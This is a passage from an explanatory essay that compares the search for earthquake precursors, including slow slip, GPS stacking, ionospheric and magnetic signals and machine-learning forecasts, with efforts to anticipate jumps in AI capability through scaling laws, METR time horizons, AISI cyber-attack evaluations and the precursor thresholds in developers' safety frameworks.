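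By 2024, when Mizrahi and colleagues reviewed the field, Italy, New Zealand and the United States all had operational forecasting systems. The 20 experts they consulted agreed that forecasters should design public messages with the people who would use them, but disagreed about whether the models and tests should also depend on the user. Another objection is that forecasting may draw attention away from buildings. Selvaggi told the appeal court that the only useful protection against earthquakes was the hazard map, which engineers can use to decide how strong to make a building. L'Aquila had been in the highest category for years, but many of its buildings could not withstand a magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

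## Slow slip, satellite and machine-learning claims since 2011

The forecasting systems that Italy and other countries now run rely on the earthquake catalogue. A precursor could improve them only if it provided information about a fault that the catalogue does not. Since 2011 researchers have searched for precursors in much larger datasets, including records from GPS networks with hundreds of stations. The leading candidate has been slow slip, in which a fault moves aseismically and might speed up until it breaks.

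### Forty-four minutes before Izmit

On 17 August 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake near Izmit, in north-western Turkey, killed more than 17,000 people. Bouchon (2011), in *Extended Nucleation of the 1999 Mw 7.6 Izmit Earthquake*, reported that foreshocks had begun 44 minutes before the mainshock, at the point where it started. The evidence came mainly from one seismometer 14 kilometres from the epicentre. It saved data only when the shaking passed a threshold, so only about nine of the last 45 minutes were kept. Bouchon's team found 18 foreshocks of magnitude 0.3 to 2.7 in this data, and a search for fainter copies of the same waveform raised the total to about 40.

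The team argued that the foreshocks had repeatedly broken the same small patch of fault, because their waveforms were nearly identical and the S wave always arrived 2.4 seconds after the P wave. An earthquake relieves the stress on the patch it breaks, so the patch could break again within minutes only if something reloaded it, as slow slip on the surrounding fault would. The four largest foreshocks came 43, 20, 12 and just under 2 minutes before the mainshock, each larger than the one before. The team interpreted this as slip that accelerated slowly at first and then sharply in the last two minutes.

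One station, however, can measure only how far away an earthquake is. A delay of 2.4 seconds corresponds to about 20 kilometres. If two foreshocks were 300 metres apart, at right angles to the path of the waves, their distances from the station would differ by only about 2 metres and their delays by 0.0003 seconds, too little to measure. Bouchon's team estimated that the patch was up to 300 metres across, so foreshocks on neighbouring patches could have appeared to come from the same one.

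In *Nucleation of the 1999 Izmit earthquake by a triggered cascade of foreshocks*, Ellsworth and Bulut (2018) tested this by adding records from nine more stations. According to Stanford News' *Stanford study casts doubt on the predictive value of earthquake foreshocks* (2018), they identified 26 foreshocks, no two of them identical. The largest ones occurred in sequence from west to east along the fault, as if each had triggered the next. ETAS describes this kind of cascade, which can occur without slow slip. Ellsworth said the foreshocks "were just like other small earthquakes".

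Yoon, Yoshimitsu and colleagues (2019), in *Foreshocks and mainshock nucleation of the 1999 Mw 7.1 Hector Mine, California*, reached the same conclusion about another 1999 earthquake. The foreshocks broke neighbouring patches of the fault with little overlap, and they did not become more frequent as the mainshock approached. The mainshock began where the foreshocks had increased the stress.

Slow slip may still precede some earthquakes. Socquet (2017) reported that GPS stations on the coast of northern Chile began moving west faster eight months before a magnitude 8.1 earthquake in April 2014. Slow slip equivalent to a magnitude 6.5 earthquake would explain the change. But Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, point out that researchers routinely observe similar episodes when no large earthquake follows.

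### Why scale matters in the laboratory

Faults in the laboratory do slip slowly before they fail. Bletery and Nocquet report that experiments and computer models consistently show this acceleration, but that it typically lasts about a microsecond. Whether a real fault would give a longer warning depends partly on how large an area must slip before the rupture can run away. A rough formula for the width L of that area is:

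L ≈ GD / Δτ

Here G is the rigidity of the rock, D is how far the fault must slip before its friction drops, and Δτ is the resulting drop in stress. With a rigidity of 30 gigapascals and a stress drop of 3 megapascals, a D of 10 micrometres gives a width of 10 centimetres, which fits inside a laboratory sample. A D of one millimetre gives 10 metres, and a D of 10 centimetres gives a kilometre. Instruments at the surface might detect slip across a kilometre of fault, but they would almost certainly miss slip across 10 metres at a depth of several kilometres.

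Nobody has measured D where large earthquakes begin. At Parkfield, strainmeter measurements showed that any starting patch was less than 30 metres across, which would put D below about 3 millimetres. Real faults are also much less uniform than laboratory ones, and Bletery and Nocquet note that this could make the slow phase much longer. Slow slip could therefore precede every earthquake and still be too small or too brief to detect.

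Foreshocks might reveal slip that instruments at the surface miss. Passelègue, Latour and colleagues (2014), who study miniature earthquakes in the laboratory, regard foreshocks as a sign of precursory slip, but add that foreshocks do not always occur, for reasons that are poorly understood. Some experiments also suggest that larger earthquakes have more slow slip beforehand. If that held for real faults, the amount of slip might indicate the magnitude of the coming earthquake.

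### GPS records from 90 earthquakes

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, of the Université Côte d'Azur in France, published a search for slip before large earthquakes that would be too small to detect in the data from any single one. They collected 3,026 GPS records from stations within 500 kilometres of the epicentres of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The records gave each station's position every five minutes for the 48 hours before the earthquake.

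For each station they calculated how it would move if slow slip had already started where the earthquake later began. They then compared this expected movement, g, with the recorded movement, u, by taking the dot product of the two. The result is positive if the station moved in the expected direction, negative if it moved the opposite way, and zero if it moved at right angles. They divided each result by the square of the station's noise level, σ, and added up all the stations and earthquakes:

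S(t) = Σ (u · g) / σ²

Independent errors should largely cancel in this sum, while even tiny movements caused by slip should add up. The sum fluctuated around zero for most of the 48 hours, then rose during roughly the last two hours. On average, slip equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake would explain the rise. Ordinary foreshocks could not explain it, because seismometers would have recorded one of about that size before most of the earthquakes.

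Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon challenged the result on their website, Earthquake Insights. Neighbouring GPS stations use the same satellites and receive their signals through much the same atmosphere, so they share errors that can make a whole network appear to move together. These shared errors are called common-mode noise. One way to remove them is to average the records from stations more than 200 kilometres from the epicentre and subtract that average from every record.

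Bletery and Nocquet removed the movement shared by stations in each network for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, and the rise disappeared. When they replaced every station's record with only the shared movement, a similar rise appeared. Noise common to each network could have produced the signal.

The 90 earthquakes contributed very unequally to the sum, because some had far more stations nearby. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Baja California, Mexico, in 2010 carried about a fifth of the weight. The published weights imply that the sum averages out noise that differed between networks no better than about 12 equally weighted earthquakes would. The rise weakened strongly when Bletery and Nocquet removed the three earthquakes with the most weight, but these were also the best recorded, so a real signal should have been clearest in them.

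Bletery and Nocquet replied to the criticism by showing that the filter can remove real slip as well as noise. Ground movement from slip weakens with the square of distance, but the number of stations grows at about the same rate, so distant stations together still carry some of the signal. They added an artificial slip signal to real noise recorded a day earlier and applied the filter. The artificial signal vanished, and a similar one appeared in the shared movement that the filter had subtracted. This makes the original signal's failure to survive the filter less decisive. However, they reported that the outcome depended on which noise they used, and that the filter generally made an artificial signal easier to see.

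They then estimated how often noise would produce such a rise. To measure the rise, they divided the average of the sum over the last 1 hour 50 minutes by the highest such average in the previous 46 hours. This ratio was 1.82 for the original 90 earthquakes.

| What they randomised | Trials with a ratio at least as high as the real one |
|---|---|
| The times of the recordings | 0.3% |
| The timing of fluctuations within each earthquake's combined record | 0.2% |
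| Which expected movement went with which station | 6.5% |
| The same, leaving out the Tohoku earthquake | 8% |

The first two results show that such a rise is rare at an arbitrary time. The last two are more relevant to the dispute because they come from tests that kept the real recordings, including any shared noise, and checked whether the stations moved in the pattern that slip would cause. Even with the expected movements shuffled, the ratio was typically 1.23, and Bletery and Nocquet accept that shared noise may account for a significant part of the signal. The remaining evidence for slip, at 6.5 to 8%, is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

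Two further tests favoured slip. The ratio was highest when Bletery and Nocquet assumed slip at the earthquakes' true starting points, compared with points 50 kilometres or more away. It was high only when the assumed direction of slip was within 30 degrees of the real one. But all these tests use the same final two hours of data, so they are not independent confirmations. Bletery and Nocquet also call their averaging window arbitrary.

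They later expanded the data to 109 earthquakes and 5,015 stations. The ratio rose to 2.1, although the sum now fell in the last few minutes before the earthquakes. A stricter test would use only earthquakes after the 2023 paper, with the window and ratio fixed as published. This would exclude the original 90 earthquakes and two Japanese earthquakes from 2021 that account for much of the weight added by the expansion.

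Bletery and Nocquet withdrew one part of their original claim, that an unusual oscillation had preceded the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. In 2024, Hirose and colleagues applied the same stacking method to tiltmeter data and found no slow slip before Tohoku. However, they could exclude only slip equivalent to magnitude 6.4 or more. The GPS result requires slightly less than that on average, so the two findings are compatible.

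According to *precursory signal*, a web page about the GPS study, the result cannot be used to predict earthquakes. The rise is barely visible even with thousands of records combined, and Bletery and Nocquet cannot tell whether it comes from all the earthquakes or only a few. A warning would also require knowing how often a fault slips this way for two hours and then stops.

### Electrons above Tohoku

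GPS signals also pass through the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, where free electrons delay them. Researchers can use the delay to estimate the number of electrons along the path. Kosuke Heki, a geophysicist at Hokkaido University, reported that this number jumped about 40 minutes before the Tohoku earthquake. By 2016 he had found changes 20 to 40 minutes before 11 large earthquakes, according to an article by Erin Ross in Science Notes.

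Researchers disagree about what could cause such a change. Friedemann Freund, a geophysicist at NASA's Ames Research Center, squeezed one end of a rock and measured a positive charge at the other. He thinks stressed faults also produce a positive charge, which pulls electrons down from the ionosphere. Sergey Pulinets, in Moscow, reports electron changes several days before earthquakes and attributes them to radon. Freund thinks there is too little radon for that. One laboratory could not reproduce Freund's rock experiments, which he blames on differences in its method.

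The main objection is that the ionosphere changes constantly, mainly because of the Sun. Eleven earthquakes preceded by a jump don't show how often jumps occur without an earthquake. If similar jumps occurred above a region once a month, and the region had a great earthquake once a century, there would be about 1,200 jumps for every great earthquake. Fabrizio Masci, of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, reviewed several of these studies and found no evidence that earthquakes had caused the anomalies.

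The choice of baseline can also create an apparent jump in electron numbers. These numbers vary through the day, so a researcher has to estimate the normal level. If that estimate uses data from after a great earthquake, when the shaking and tsunami have disturbed the ionosphere, an ordinary level before the earthquake may look high.

The claims are also hard to test because the reported signals vary, appearing anywhere from less than an hour to days before an earthquake, and from directly over the epicentre to hundreds of miles away. Philip Stark, the statistician who helped show that a simple clustering rule can pass a weak test, told Ross he would be surprised if researchers were not finding associations in so much data. Freund attributes false alarms to faults that released their stress slowly, without an earthquake. This may sometimes be true, but it can excuse any false alarm unless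 someone measures the slow slip independently. Heki himself said it was too early to use the signals for prediction.

### Ten years of magnetometer records

QuakeFinder, a Californian project inspired partly by Freund's theory, tried to detect magnetic pulses from stressed faults. It had 125 stations in California by 2016, each able to detect pulses from up to about 16 kilometres away. In 2010 its researchers reported that pulses had begun two weeks before a magnitude 5.4 earthquake near San Jose in 2007. They hoped to forecast larger earthquakes to within one or two weeks, 20 to 40 kilometres and one unit of magnitude.

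In 2022, William Heavlin and colleagues, including QuakeFinder's founder, published a much better test, which used a case-control design, a method common in medicine, to compare magnetic records from before earthquakes with records from other times. This addresses the main weakness of the Loma Prieta claim, which rested on a single earthquake. They found what they called a "modest signal" 24 to 72 hours before earthquakes, but it was not accurate enough to predict an earthquake's time, place and size.

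A statistically detectable signal can have very little practical value. If a magnetic pattern appeared before 60% of earthquakes and in 50% of ordinary periods, a large enough study would detect the difference, but seeing the pattern would raise the chance of an earthquake by only a fifth. A single magnitude 5 earthquake raises it far more. QuakeFinder stopped collecting data in 2023.

### Machine learning and leaked answers

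Machine-learning studies usually start with the earthquake catalogue. A program calculates dozens of statistics from recent earthquakes, such as the b-value and the time since the last large one, and learns which combinations tended to precede another earthquake. Predictions for a whole country are of limited use, because a country as active as Japan will have a magnitude 5 earthquake somewhere in almost any fortnight. Quan and Gorse therefore tried to predict whether one would occur within 15 days and 24 kilometres of a previous earthquake.

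The researchers combined 33 standard statistics with a neural network that had learned to compress maps of recent earthquakes and rebuild them from a limited set of patterns. A large error in a rebuilt map meant that the distribution of magnitudes was unusual, which they thought might indicate growing stress. This error was their most useful input, and adding it improved the predictions.

Quan and Gorse also describe an error that made some earlier studies look much better than they were. Each example typically summarises the last 50 or so earthquakes, so consecutive examples share all but one of them. Some researchers shuffled their examples before dividing them into a training set and a test set. Most test examples then had near-copies in the training set, and these often had the same answer because the periods being predicted also overlapped. A program could score well by remembering those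 answers. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones, with a gap between them, prevents this.

Earthquake clustering is the other likely source of false success. Quan and Gorse repeated their test on a catalogue with aftershocks removed and concluded that their method did not depend on predicting aftershocks. A comparison with ETAS forecasts for the same circles and fortnights would be more informative. Quan and Gorse tested their method on past earthquakes, and they consider it premature to use such methods for real predictions.

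### A signal that the selection rule could create

Critical slowing down is a proposed warning sign that a system is close to a tipping point. The system recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations should grow and each measurement should be more like the last. Pasupuleti (2026), in *Pre-Seismic Quiescence Detected by K–R Critical Slowing-Down Indicators*, looked for these changes in the magnitudes of earthquakes off Japan and Chile. The indicator adds the variance of the last 50 magnitudes to a measure of how closely each magnitude resembles the one before.

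The indicator fell before large earthquakes, although theory predicts a rise. In Japan it was 17 to 21% below average on the four days tested within the last two weeks before 41 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more. In Chile it was 18 to 22% below average before 58 earthquakes. Pasupuleti attributes the fall to locked faults, which supposedly make small earthquakes more similar in magnitude. The result was statistically significant in both countries, and Pasupuleti treats the Chilean result as an independent replication.

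The 41 Japanese earthquakes were selected from 303. To exclude aftershocks, Pasupuleti included an earthquake only if no other of magnitude 6 or more had occurred in the previous 60 days. Without this rule, the signal was absent in both countries.

The rule could produce the fall by itself, because it selects only earthquakes preceded by 60 days without one of magnitude 6 or more. The Japanese catalogue averages 50 earthquakes every 29 days, and the Chilean one 50 every 50 days, so the last 50 magnitudes before a selected earthquake will usually include none that large. The average used for comparison has no such restriction and includes many periods after large earthquakes. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, with the b-values of these catalogues, removing everything of magnitude 6 or more lowers the variance of the magnitudes by about 30%. The indicator's other component would reduce this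 effect, so the rule would produce a fall of roughly 20% without any precursor.

This would also explain the timing. Three weeks before a selected earthquake, the last 50 magnitudes often reach back beyond the 60 quiet days and include a large earthquake, so the fall should be weaker, as Pasupuleti found. After the selected earthquake, its magnitude enters the calculation and raises the variance. Requiring 90 quiet days instead of 60 should strengthen the fall in Chile, and it did. The agreement between the two countries is not independent evidence if the same rule created the fall in both.

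Pasupuleti tested the indicator on a fixed stretch of an artificial ETAS catalogue and found no false signal. Applying the 60-day rule to many artificial catalogues would show how much of the fall the rule creates. Pasupuleti also estimated the probability of four significant days in a row at about 6 in a million, but admitted that this wrongly assumes the days are independent. In Japan, the calculations for one day and three days before an earthquake share about 46 of their 50 magnitudes.

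Other results in the paper are weaker. When Pasupuleti removed clustered earthquakes from the Japanese catalogue, the fall three days ahead was only 5% and not significant. A version of the indicator scored 0.549 at forecasting Japanese earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more, compared with 0.530 for ETAS and 0.5 for guessing. In Chile, the indicator did no better than guessing (0.504). Pasupuleti does not claim to predict individual earthquakes and says the method still needs a prospective test.

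### How the Collaboratory scores forecasts

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability was set up to run such tests. Researchers submit a forecast, or the program that will generate it, before the test period starts. The forecast divides a region into small cells and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each cell and magnitude range. Every competitor uses the same region, minimum magnitude and earthquake catalogue.

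The basic score is the log-likelihood. For a forecast that treats earthquakes as independent, and leaving out terms that are the same for every competitor, it is:

log L = Σ ln λᵢ − Λ

Here λᵢ is the number forecast for the cell where earthquake i occurred, and Λ is the total number forecast. Suppose two forecasters each expect five earthquakes in a region of 100 cells. One spreads them evenly, while the other puts four in ten cells. If four earthquakes occur, three of them in those ten cells, the second forecaster gains 1.2 per earthquake over the first, equivalent to forecasting a little over three times the rate where each earthquake occurred. Forecasting high numbers everywhere does not help, because Λ rises too. If the first forecaster had doubled every number, their total score would have dropped by 2.2.

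The Collaboratory also tests whether each forecast is consistent with the earthquakes observed, for example whether their total number fell within the forecast range. A forecast can perform better than all the others and still fail this test.

The best forecasts have mostly relied on simple patterns in past earthquakes. In a five-year test in California that began in 2006, the most successful forecast, by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, assumed that larger earthquakes would occur near where small ones had been common. Over days and weeks, forecasts get most of their skill from the clustering of earthquakes, which Zhuang and Sornette identify as the main source of predictability in time.

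Clustering alone can provide a large gain. If half of a region's earthquakes occurred in 1% of the time, and a forecaster could identify that 1% in advance, the gain over a forecast that assumes a constant rate would be 1.6 per earthquake. Forecasting five times the average rate at the time of every earthquake would give the same gain.

EEPAS ("Every Earthquake a Precursor According to Scale"), one of the more successful models for longer-term forecasting, treats each earthquake as a weak precursor. It is based on the observation that small earthquakes often become larger and more frequent before a major one. In the model, each earthquake raises the forecast rate of later, generally larger earthquakes nearby, and larger earthquakes raise it over a wider area and a longer time. The model leaves out the first days after each earthquake to avoid counting ordinary aftershocks, and it assumes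 that some major earthquakes have no precursors.

Chung, Cho and Wen (2025), in *The EEPAS Model Revisited*, report that EEPAS has consistently outperformed models with constant earthquake rates in regional studies, which is a weaker standard than beating a model that includes clustering. In the early studies, researchers also picked out the precursory patterns by hand, which left room for judgment. Chung and colleagues automated this step and released the program publicly, with a link to the Collaboratory's testing software, so that other researchers can repeat the work.

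Zhuang and Sornette show mathematically that data from outside the earthquake catalogue, such as GPS measurements, could further improve forecasts if they contain information about future earthquakes that the catalogue lacks. To test the GPS signal this way, researchers would have to turn it into a forecast, update it every few minutes, and score it in ordinary weeks as well as before earthquakes.

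## Whether jumps in AI capability are announced by earlier trends

Some AI researchers hope for the kind of warning that seismologists have not found. They expect weaker AI systems to show signs of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, before a stronger system acquires it. Forecasters extend trends in test scores. Developers train small models to predict how a large one will perform, and their safety teams choose easier "precursor tasks" that trigger precautions when a model completes them. These methods rest on different assumptions, so one could work even if the others fail.

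### Small models and sudden abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment (a token) in a huge amount of text. Developers call its average error the loss. As the computing power C used for training grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ + c

Developers find a, b and c by training small models, then use the curve to predict the loss of a much larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prospective test of this method. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of that power. Both predictions were close. Seismologists have no comparable way to predict an earthquake's size from its first small slip.

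A developer cannot infer a model's particular abilities from its loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, when accuracy rose sharply. LaMDA, another family of models, needed about 10²³.

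Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that gave credit only for an exactly correct answer and one for multiple-choice questions. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the success rate from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. At 0.1%, a model would usually get no answers right on a 100-question test, so a steadily improving ability would seem to appear suddenly.

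Zhengxiao Du and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2024, reporting that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring that gave partial credit. The same year, Schaeffer and others found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers. Charlie Snell and colleagues partly solved the prediction problem by giving small models extra training on the task in question, which made the jump appear earlier. They used this to predict the jump in models with up to four times the computing power, a much shorter range than the thousandfold in OpenAI's test.

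Partial credit also matters less to someone defending a network, because an intruder who fails at the last step has not taken it over. A model's size is now a weaker guide to what it can do, because developers can let the same model work for longer on a problem. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models were probably still improving at simulated network attacks when they had used 100 million tokens.

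### One trend, three dates

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

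In January 2026 METR published revised time horizons with three doubling times, each from a fit starting in a different year. The table extends each trend from the highest horizon in that data, 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), to a working month of 167 hours.

| Start of fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
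| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by almost 18 months. The Parkfield date depended on a similar choice, since its narrow margin came from leaving out the 1934 earthquake. However, a forecaster can check an AI trend much sooner. At these rates, the horizon would have reached about 8, 10 or 14 hours by the end of March 2026. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested that month. This result favours the fastest rate, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

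METR also changed how it measures. At Parkfield, new ways of calculating magnitudes produced an apparent lull in small earthquakes. METR's January revision expanded its task set from 170 to 228, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lower early values and higher later ones steepened the trend, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better, so the faster rate may also be more accurate, but part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

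In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. This made little difference to the trend. Even if the latest value fell by 20% and the values from early 2024 stayed the same, the doubling time since 2024 would increase only from 89 days to about 92.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far the trend depends on METR's method by allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the fastest rate would move the date of a one-month horizon by three and a half months. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the doubling time could be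 wrong too.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. His analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Almost half the doublings between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell within this easy range. The horizon kept growing beyond it, doubling about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Opus 4.5 nine months later.

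METR's measurements are weakest at the top of the scale. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of more than two doublings. By February 2026, METR considered the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of them. Its next major update, in November, was Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

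A trend on a benchmark may also not carry over to ordinary work. METR describes the tasks in its tracker as "cleaner" than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique from November 2026, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that models succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Extending the benchmark trend gave horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR had expected some of this gap, because a specialist often does a task much faster than the generally skilled people whose times METR uses to measure task length, but it had estimated a difference of up to tenfold.

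Agents have still improved quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of infrastructure code. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may have come from staff changing which tasks they gave the agents as the models got better.

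### When the trend broke

AISI's work on hacking includes a clear example of a trend that failed. The institute estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete 80% of the time, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the fit looked stable.

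Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then "substantially exceeded" both trends. When AISI published these results in May, it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The earlier stability did not rule out a break, because leaving out past models one at a time shows only how much the line depends on each of them, not whether the next model will fall on it.

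AISI could not measure the size of the break well either, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Similarly, a seismometer that goes off its scale records that the shaking was strong but not how strong.

Other measures show less of a break. The research group Epoch AI devised a broad index of AI capability. According to the same Russian report, OpenAI's version of this index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch has measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. Epoch did find an acceleration on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have focused their training. On a fourth measure, Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

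METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave the most detailed look inside a company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their main figures. Scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but this estimate is very uncertain.

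These figures can be interpreted in other ways. METR itself warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's public gains came from catching up with competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

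Outsiders and insiders may see different patterns in the same period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He sees steady acceleration once he includes models that Anthropic had not released. A developer can therefore see a trend leading up to what looks like a jump to the public, so it matters who would receive a warning as well as whether one exists.

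### Precursor tasks and the time they allow

Developers have written precursor tasks into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of hacking capability. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, and a score above the mark indicates that the model may have reached the level.

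Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Anthropic committed in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) to testing after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months, with a safety margin for improvement between tests.

The warning time that such a threshold provides depends on an estimated trend. It equals the number of doublings between the precursor task and the dangerous one, multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose the alert comes at a two-hour horizon and the danger begins three doublings later, at 16 hours. The developer would have 24 months to prepare at AISI's November 2025 rate, 14 months at its February 2026 rate, and less than nine months at METR's fastest rate. If one new model improves by three doublings, it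 passes both thresholds at once.

Earlier models' results gave some sign of the jump in capability in 2026. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 on average. About two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

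A simple calculation suggests that this jump was smaller than it looks. If a model must complete the steps in order and has the same chance of failing at each, an average of 16 steps implies a failure rate of about 4.7% per step. It would then finish all 32 steps about 22% of the time, and would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. Reducing the failure rate to 1.6% per step raises the completion rate to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so one hard step could block a model that finds the others easy. Still, the average of 16 was evidence that full completion might be close.

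OpenAI also assigned its levels in order, High before Critical. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, on 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated that model as its first High model in cybersecurity, as a precaution. Almost seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical one in *Path to Astra*. The order is weak evidence, since Critical is by definition the harder level to reach. The interval is the useful finding, and OpenAI could not have known in February how long it would be.

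If models keep improving, they will nearly always complete an easier task before a harder one. Treating the easier task as a precursor, with no deadline for the harder one to follow, therefore gives a hit rate close to 100% but has almost no value as a forecast. To be useful, a precursor task must predict when the dangerous ability will arrive better than the general trend does. Seismologists apply an equivalent test to earthquake precursors when they compare them with a forecast that already accounts for the clustering of earthquakes.

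Someone also has to choose the task beforehand. In December 2026, Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities in ways people had not considered, and that "Some of them will seem obvious in hindsight." A researcher who looks for the precursor after the ability has appeared can choose from thousands of earlier test results.

### How many alarms were false?

Nobody appears to have published a count of false alarms and misses for AI warnings comparable to the alert log at Parkfield. A few expectations are specific enough to compare with what happened:

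| Expectation | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| An eight-hour METR horizon by August 2025 | GPT-5 at 2.3 hours, later revised to 3.6 | Too fast |
| AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, February 2026 | Two models far above the line | Too slow |
| AI speeds up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, mostly due to AI | Too slow |
| Tasks lasting months by late 2026, in *AI 2027* | Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for real research at OpenAI | Too fast, if real work is the measure |

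The first and third rows both involve the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably good arguments that 2025 might bring very fast progress, such as an eight-hour horizon by August. Instead, he found progress perhaps somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt then expected the smaller speed-up for 2026. Greenblatt was an informed forecaster, but he underestimated the next change after the very fast progress suggested for 2025 had not occurred.

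Two errors in each direction can't be used to estimate an error rate, because writers chose these examples as worth discussing. An estimate would require checking every forecast and every threshold in a fixed period, including the many model releases for which nobody had predicted anything unusual.

Safety levels are even harder to score, because developers often act before they know whether a model has reached one. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them, and OpenAI's first High designation in cybersecurity was also a precaution. This is sensible if caution has few drawbacks, but the alarm counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm. At Parkfield, by contrast, an A alert had clearly failed if 72 hours passed without a magnitude 6 earthquake.

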